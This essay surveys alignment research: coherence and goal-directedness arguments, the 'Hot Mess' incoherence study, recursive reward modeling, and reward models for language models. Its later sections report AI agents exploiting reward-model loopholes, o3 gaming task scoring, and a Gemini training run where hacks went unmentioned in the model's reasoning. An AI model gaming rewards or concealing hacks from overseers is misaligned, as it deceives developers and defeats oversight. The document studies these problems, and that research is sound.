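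Shah thought these problems were real and neglected, but disagreed about solutions. People have worked on philosophy for thousands of years, and he doubted an AI system could do better on its first try without their feedback. In many cases he would trust real people with something at stake over idealized people reasoning from afar. He hoped instead to train the people who supervise AI to be more cautious and humble. He saw deliberate corruption as just one of the bad things that competing superintelligent AI systems might do, and compared this risk to that of nuclear war today. He preferred to avoid such competition, though he admitted this seemed very hard.

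Dai's answer appeared in Alignment Newsletter #38. Superintelligent AI systems might be very good at cooperating, which would solve most of the problems of competition. But the terms of cooperation would probably reflect each system's power, which might favor simple values over complicated or uncertain ones. Shah found this plausible but wasn't confident either way. If Dai is right, avoiding war wouldn't be enough to protect people who are still working out what they value.

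Shah raised some of the same difficulties in his podcast interview with Lucas Perry, which he summarized in #38. People can infer each other's goals, probably because they plan in similar ways, but they have very different ideas about how the future should go. A utility function fit for long-term optimization would also have to specify things like what makes someone the same person over time and how to value the creation of new people. An AI system could instead run IRL continuously and update its goals as people change, though nobody knew how to make this work. It could also follow norms or accept correction. Shah wanted only that the person and the AI system together have a goal, which leaves open whether the AI system needs one of its own.

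### Does intelligence imply goals?

According to a well-known argument, a superintelligent AI must have goals. Suppose you prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a little for each swap. Someone can keep trading you around this circle until you run out of money. *Coherence arguments* show that to avoid such sure losses, an agent has to act as if it maximizes expected utility. A superintelligent agent would presumably fix any such flaw that people could spot, so it would look to them like an expected utility maximizer. Many researchers considered such maximizers dangerous, because an agent with almost any goal has reason to protect that goal from change.

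In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah replied that every agent looks like an expected utility maximizer. Take any policy, and let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the next action. Define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The policy scores 1 at every step, and any policy that departs from it scores less. A robot that only twitches therefore maximizes expected utility, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". This is nearly the same construction as Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner, which they used to show that an observer can learn little about someone's goals from behavior alone. Shah used it to show that knowing an agent has some utility function does little to help you predict its behavior.

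Shah argued that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it could contain an excellent model of the world and not act on it. He fully agreed that nobody would build one, but this means the case for expecting AI to have goals rests on what people are likely to build, not on intelligence itself. He also expected a system that maximized an explicitly written utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because any function people can write down must be fairly simple.

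In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued that coherence matters even if it rules out no behavior, because it changes which behavior is likely. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits what an agent does, but the agent's actual preferences may conflict with one another. Her example is an assistant that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then takes $1 off in exchange for using the gym only in the evening. You now pay $6 for less than you had for $5. The assistant might want that exact series of purchases, but more likely it wants you to have both money and a good membership and weighs them inconsistently. In that case, both the assistant and its makers have a reason to change how it weighs them. Grace expected such changes to make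 an agent less wasteful, and so more effective at pursuing something like its original aims. She didn't know how strong this pressure toward coherence was, and noted that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

Shah and Grace resolved much of their disagreement in the comments on Grace's LessWrong post. Shah explained that he had meant to attack the step from being intelligent to caring about anything. Grace had in mind the step from weak, inconsistent goals to strong ones, and Shah agreed that her argument made sense there. Richard Ngo objected that nobody could say what it means for a real agent to have a utility function inside it. He compared utility to a video game character's health points, which have something to do with health and might help a doctor decide whom to treat first, but would not help anyone design an artificial liver.

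### The "hot mess" study

If Grace is right, more capable systems should on the whole become more consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, measured something close to this. They asked whether AI models fail by making the same mistake each time or by doing something different each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

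error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, questions about topics such as being shut down, and 500 software problems. The team generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the team also split the answers to each science question at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones but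 substantially more incoherent, and the software problems showed the same pattern.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower overall error. As model size increased, errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The team also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

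The LessWrong writer RobertM disputed these conclusions in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). In another model family, Gemma 3, incoherence fell as models got larger in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. RobertM also objected to the measure because a model with a tiny error can still have high incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, apologized for the hasty accompanying blog post and revised its wording. But he maintained that larger models don't reliably make more consistent errors, and that the effect of task length is extremely robust.

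The word "incoherence" can be misleading, as the team's formula for software tasks shows. Suppose a model's code passes a certain test a fraction *q* of the time. The error is 1 − *q*, the squared bias is (1 − *q*)² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so the incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is *q*. A model that never passes scores 0, while one that passes nine times out of ten scores 0.9. Shah's robot would also score 0 if it made the same useless twitch every time.

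No experiment could refute Shah's argument, since it concerns what follows logically from intelligence. The study is more relevant to Grace's argument. If size alone created a strong force toward coherence, larger models should have made more consistent errors on hard questions, and they didn't reliably do so. But Grace was writing about conflicts between an agent's preferences, and an agent with one fixed goal and clumsy methods would look incoherent by this measure. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that a deceptive AI system would show up as bias, but that is true only if the test gives it a reason to deceive, which a science quiz rarely does. The models also date from 2025. The study is therefore weak evidence against a strong force from size alone, and hardly any evidence about systems that companies deliberately train to pursue long tasks.

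### Narrow value learning and a later complaint

On 5 January 2019, Shah addressed whether people will build goal-directed systems anyway. His chapter on narrow value learning also began only that month, and the sequence ended on 3 February.

After the release of GPT-4, some LessWrong users complained that alignment writing from this period had made few predictions that anyone could test before AI became dangerous. One of them cited Shah's work on inferring preferences from the state of a room. Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov had described a household robot that does damage as it cleans because its reward function leaves out things people want unchanged. The critic argued that if someone built a robot that cleaned well, broke no vases and let its owner switch it off, much of this problem would be solved, but expected many people to say that this had never been the hard part. Another user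 replied that researchers had said so at the time, in a discussion of whether methods that protect vases would work for a superintelligence.

Shah agreed that his original picture of alignment as the search for a utility function had been "clearly wrong". He said he wrote the sequence mainly because people on LessWrong seemed too attached to that picture, and that he had probably worried about small errors in an AI system's values until around mid-2019. The complaint doesn't affect the impossibility result, which is mathematical. It has more force against the coherence debate, because neither Shah nor Grace named an observation that would show how strongly a real AI system tends toward goals.

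## Reward modeling: training agents on learned human judgments

In November 2018, DeepMind's safety team proposed a research programme built on narrow value learning (Leike et al., *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*). The team wanted agents that do what a user intends on tasks for which nobody can write a reward function. It proposed learning the reward function from the user's evaluations, one task at a time, and limited the problem to a single agent with a single user.

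IRL also learns a reward function, but by watching the person perform the task. Leike's team considered this an inefficient way to communicate. Telling a machine that you want coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making coffee at eight for several days while it watches. Judging also takes less skill than demonstrating, since you can recognize a good backflip without being able to do one.

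### The training loop

1. The agent acts, and a person evaluates some of its behavior, for example by choosing the better of two short video clips.
2. The researchers fit a reward model, usually a neural network, to predict these evaluations.
3. They train the agent by reinforcement learning to get as much predicted reward as possible.
4. The agent now behaves differently, so the person evaluates some of the new behavior, and the loop repeats.

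RL is so slow that an agent could take weeks of playing time to learn one Atari game. Nobody can score every move, so the agent needs a reward model.

For comparisons, the usual method adds up the predicted reward over each clip. If the totals are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

With totals of 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person chooses clip 1 and 1.31 if they choose clip 2, so surprising choices change the model more. As with chess ratings, only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

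This is the noisy rationality of IRL again, applied to judgments instead of actions, and it has the same weakness with systematic mistakes.

Leike's team assumed that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating results is easier than producing them.

In support of the first, they pointed out that if good behavior is possible at all, a suitable reward function always exists, namely one that gives a reward only when everything the agent has done so far is acceptable. Shah's utility function for a twitching robot is built in much the same way and has the same limitation. As Leike's team acknowledged, the argument proves that a suitable function exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a realistic amount of data.

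They supported the second with an analogy from computer science. Finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed route is quick. The analogy is weaker for the tasks where learning a reward function would be most useful, such as writing a business plan, because someone judging a plan lacks the exact definition of correctness that someone checking a route has.

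### Helpers for tasks that people can't judge

Leike's team proposed recursive reward modeling for results that are too long, too technical or too slow to appear for a person to evaluate alone. Suppose a user wants to train an agent to write a fantasy novel. Each evaluation would require reading a whole book, so the user first trains helper agents to summarize the plot, check the grammar, follow the characters' development and assess the prose. These jobs are easier than writing a novel, and people can judge the results, so ordinary reward modeling works for them. The user can then use the helpers' reports to evaluate novels and train the novel-writing agent.

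In general, agent *A*ₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate agent *A*ₖ, which can then help with a harder task. If each step produces an aligned agent, the whole chain is aligned, as in a proof by induction. This argument requires the evaluation to cover everything that matters. If no helper checks whether the novel plagiarizes another book, for example, the agent writing it may learn to plagiarize. The argument also requires that errors not grow along the chain, and Leike's team left open whether small mistakes by the helpers would lead to larger ones in the agents they help train.

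Their paper names five challenges, with ten possible remedies.

- People can supply only a limited amount of feedback. They could give it in ordinary language, or separately for details such as spelling and for larger matters such as plot. The system could also ask about the cases it is least sure of, or learn from existing books and films. (Leike's team estimated that annotating every film on the Internet Movie Database longer than 40 minutes would cost about $50 million.)
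- The reward model learns from situations the agent has visited and may be wrong about others. Continued feedback helps, as do model designs that generalize better and good estimates of uncertainty, which let the agent defer to a person in unfamiliar situations.
- In *reward hacking*, the agent gets more reward than its designers intended by exploiting a loophole. It may exploit an error in the reward model or tamper with the machinery that computes the reward. Developers could train other agents to look for loopholes first. The remedy for wireheading also applies to tampering: the agent can score its plans with its current reward model.
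- Some outcomes are unacceptable even once, such as a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient. People could give feedback on hypothetical behavior or set rules that block certain actions. A block is safer than a large penalty, because the agent might expect enough later reward to outweigh a penalty.
- Even with a correct reward model, the agent may not learn to maximize it, perhaps because it stops exploring too early. Adversarial tests could expose such failures, and developers could adjust the reward model to the agent's weaknesses.

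Leike's team described these as directions to explore rather than solutions. They thought errors in the reward model were "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling", since nobody knew whether improvements to the model would keep pace with agents that exploit it.

### Nine Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested the basic loop without the helpers. Atari games have a true score, which the researchers could hide from the agent and then use to measure how well it had learned. An expert game tester played each game a few times, and the agent began by imitating these demonstrations. It then trained for 50 million steps while an annotator compared up to 6,800 pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. At the team's assumed rate of 750 comparisons an hour, this takes about nine hours. The clips cover less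 than 1% of the agent's experience.

In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the higher true score. The table gives average scores for the runs of this kind that used all 6,800 comparisons. These runs also used automatically generated comparisons that ranked the expert's clips above the agent's early ones. The last column gives scores for an agent of the same type that trained on the true score.

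| Game | Expert's demonstrations | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
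| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

About 1,000 comparisons were enough for the agent to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Ibarz's team claimed superhuman play in Pong and Enduro. The agent also outscored the expert in Breakout, where the expert played poorly. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent never learned to return to the surface, partly because comparisons show which clip is better but not by how much. Comparing rewards of 10 and 11 gives the same answer as comparing 10 and 100.

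Human contractors replaced the program in some runs. The results were usually similar, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractor penalized deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent sometimes got more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. The comparison formula can't distinguish systematic misjudgments like these from correct judgments. Random errors, which affected 5 to 10% of the contractors' answers, did little harm except in Montezuma's Revenge.

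Ibarz's team also froze finished reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes, and their predicted reward rose while their true score collapsed. When the annotator kept comparing new clips during training, such exploits were only temporary, because they soon appeared in the clips and the annotator could mark them as bad.

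This is good evidence for continued feedback in Atari, where an exploit looks bad to anyone watching or loses points that a program can count. It is much weaker evidence for the tasks recursive reward modeling was meant for, where a person can't recognize a bad result without help.

### Amplification, debate and Shah's objections

Recursive reward modeling resembled two existing proposals. In Paul Christiano's *iterated amplification*, the approach behind Ought's Factored Cognition, each new agent learns to match what a person can do with the previous agent's help. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, two agents argue about a question, and a person picks the winner based on whose statements were more true and useful. Debate's main assumption is that telling the truth is easier than lying. Leike's team called the first experiments promising, but left open whether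 people could judge accurately when the debaters were better than them at persuasion and deception.

In Alignment Newsletter #34, Shah found recursive reward modeling less recursive than amplification or debate. An argument can be pictured as a tree, in which each claim rests on smaller arguments of the same kind. Amplification teaches a system to split and combine these arguments, while a debate follows a single path down the tree. In recursive reward modeling, by contrast, the helpers usually do a different sort of task from the agent they help to evaluate. For example, a helper might summarize the plot of a novel the agent has written, which isn't a smaller version of writing the novel.

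He also objected that the method needs tasks that finish quickly. An agent that teaches children math would take days or months to produce anything to evaluate. Leike's team had given delayed effects as one reason for using helpers, but a helper could only predict how the children would do, so the reward would be no better than that prediction.

Shah's last objection was to reward functions themselves. He granted that separating the goal from the behavior has practical advantages, because it can use any advance in RL immediately and a reward function often takes less human effort to learn. But the design has people specify what they want through a reward function, and people find reward functions unintuitive. If agents could work with natural language, he suspected he wouldn't want to translate it into a reward function and then optimize that.

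Vika (2018) announced the paper on LessWrong in *New safety research agenda*, where Wei Dai asked whether it was just a part of Christiano's agenda. Leike replied that he wasn't entirely sure. His team had understood amplification as imitating how an expert reasons, whereas their own method only requires people to evaluate outcomes. But "amplification" seemed to cover so much, including AlphaGo, that he couldn't tell what it excluded. Christiano answered that recursive reward modeling fits his framework, though he understood that DeepMind had reached it mostly independently. He didn't count debate as a form of amplification, but expected both to work or both to fail. Dai pointed out that an earlier post by Christiano had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively, and nobody in the thread named any new part of the basic idea. The paper's main contribution was probably its detailed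 list of problems and experiments, which other researchers could start on immediately.

Christiano's posts in the same newsletter issue describe a related design, an agent that takes whichever action its operator would most approve of after long reflection. Such an agent can't beat its operator at chess unless the operator consults it while judging, which again uses AI to help with evaluation. A poor scoring rule can also lead the agent to take risks no sensible person would. Suppose a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and the operator gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other. If the agent believes the operator knows whether the bridge will hold, it expects a score of 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for stopping, so it drives across.

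Dai also asked what happens if the user is the unsafe part. A person's judgment may be reliable only in familiar conditions, which a powerful agent could change. Leike agreed that this was important but said it was outside the paper's scope, because he considered aligning one agent with one user the hardest technical part. Dai replied that the two problems can't be fully separated. If a user's values make sense only in familiar situations, and an agent follows them in an unfamiliar one where they are little more than random guesses, few people would call the agent aligned.

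About a year later, in Alignment Newsletter #79, Shah wrote that he had become more optimistic about recursive reward modeling, mainly because he now saw more value in methods for specific tasks than in trying to infer "human values". He didn't withdraw his earlier objections. The same issue covered work by Siddharth Reddy and others on unacceptable outcomes. Their system generates hypothetical behavior for a person to label as good, neutral or unsafe. It picks cases where the reward model is uncertain, predicts very high or very low reward, or has seen nothing similar. The researchers argued that an agent could learn this way without ever doing anything unsafe. Shah disagreed because a generator that has seen only safe behavior will probably produce only safe examples, and in the experiments the generator had learned from random actions, which can be unsafe.

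### From Atari to language models

Reward models became a standard part of training language models. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022, people ranked several answers to each request, and researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings with the same comparison formula. They then trained the language model on the predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The penalty limits how much the language model can exploit errors in the reward model. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

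In 2024 an OpenAI team that included Leike trained a model to help human raters by criticizing computer code. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms. This first step of the recursion worked, but it was tested on code, where a person can usually check a reported bug.

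Evidence about larger gaps in ability is less encouraging. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. With a gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, they estimated that the overseer would succeed in about 52% of debates but only 9 to 14% of the time in the other three games, one of which involved finding a hidden flaw in code. No people took part, so the study doesn't measure how well an assisted person would do, but it suggests that the success of oversight will depend heavily on the task.

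Reward hacking also persisted. In 2025 the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's o3 model gamed the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. In the first set, the model could often see the scoring code, which probably explains much of the difference.

A natural response is to penalize any shortcut that the overseer can see. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which such a penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't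 mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small and contributed to no released model, so the percentages are weak evidence of how Gemini behaves in ordinary use. But as with the frozen reward models in Atari, the measure improved while the behavior got worse. This failure is also harder to correct, because the training removed the evidence an overseer would have used to notice it.

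Shah's preference for natural language has partly been met. In #79 he suggested that specifying a task might be as simple as giving instructions in words, since understanding an instruction includes knowing not to follow it to a literal extreme. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, presents a public document in ordinary English describing how the company's models should behave. The revision organizes it around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, so that models can use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

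However, a written specification doesn't necessarily replace the reward function. In a method OpenAI published in December 2024, one model reads the company's written safety rules and grades another model's answers, and the grades serve as reward. This is very close to translating language into reward, which Shah had hoped to avoid. A specification also has to give guidance on difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version much like the old one and complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers, which teach a model little about hard cases.
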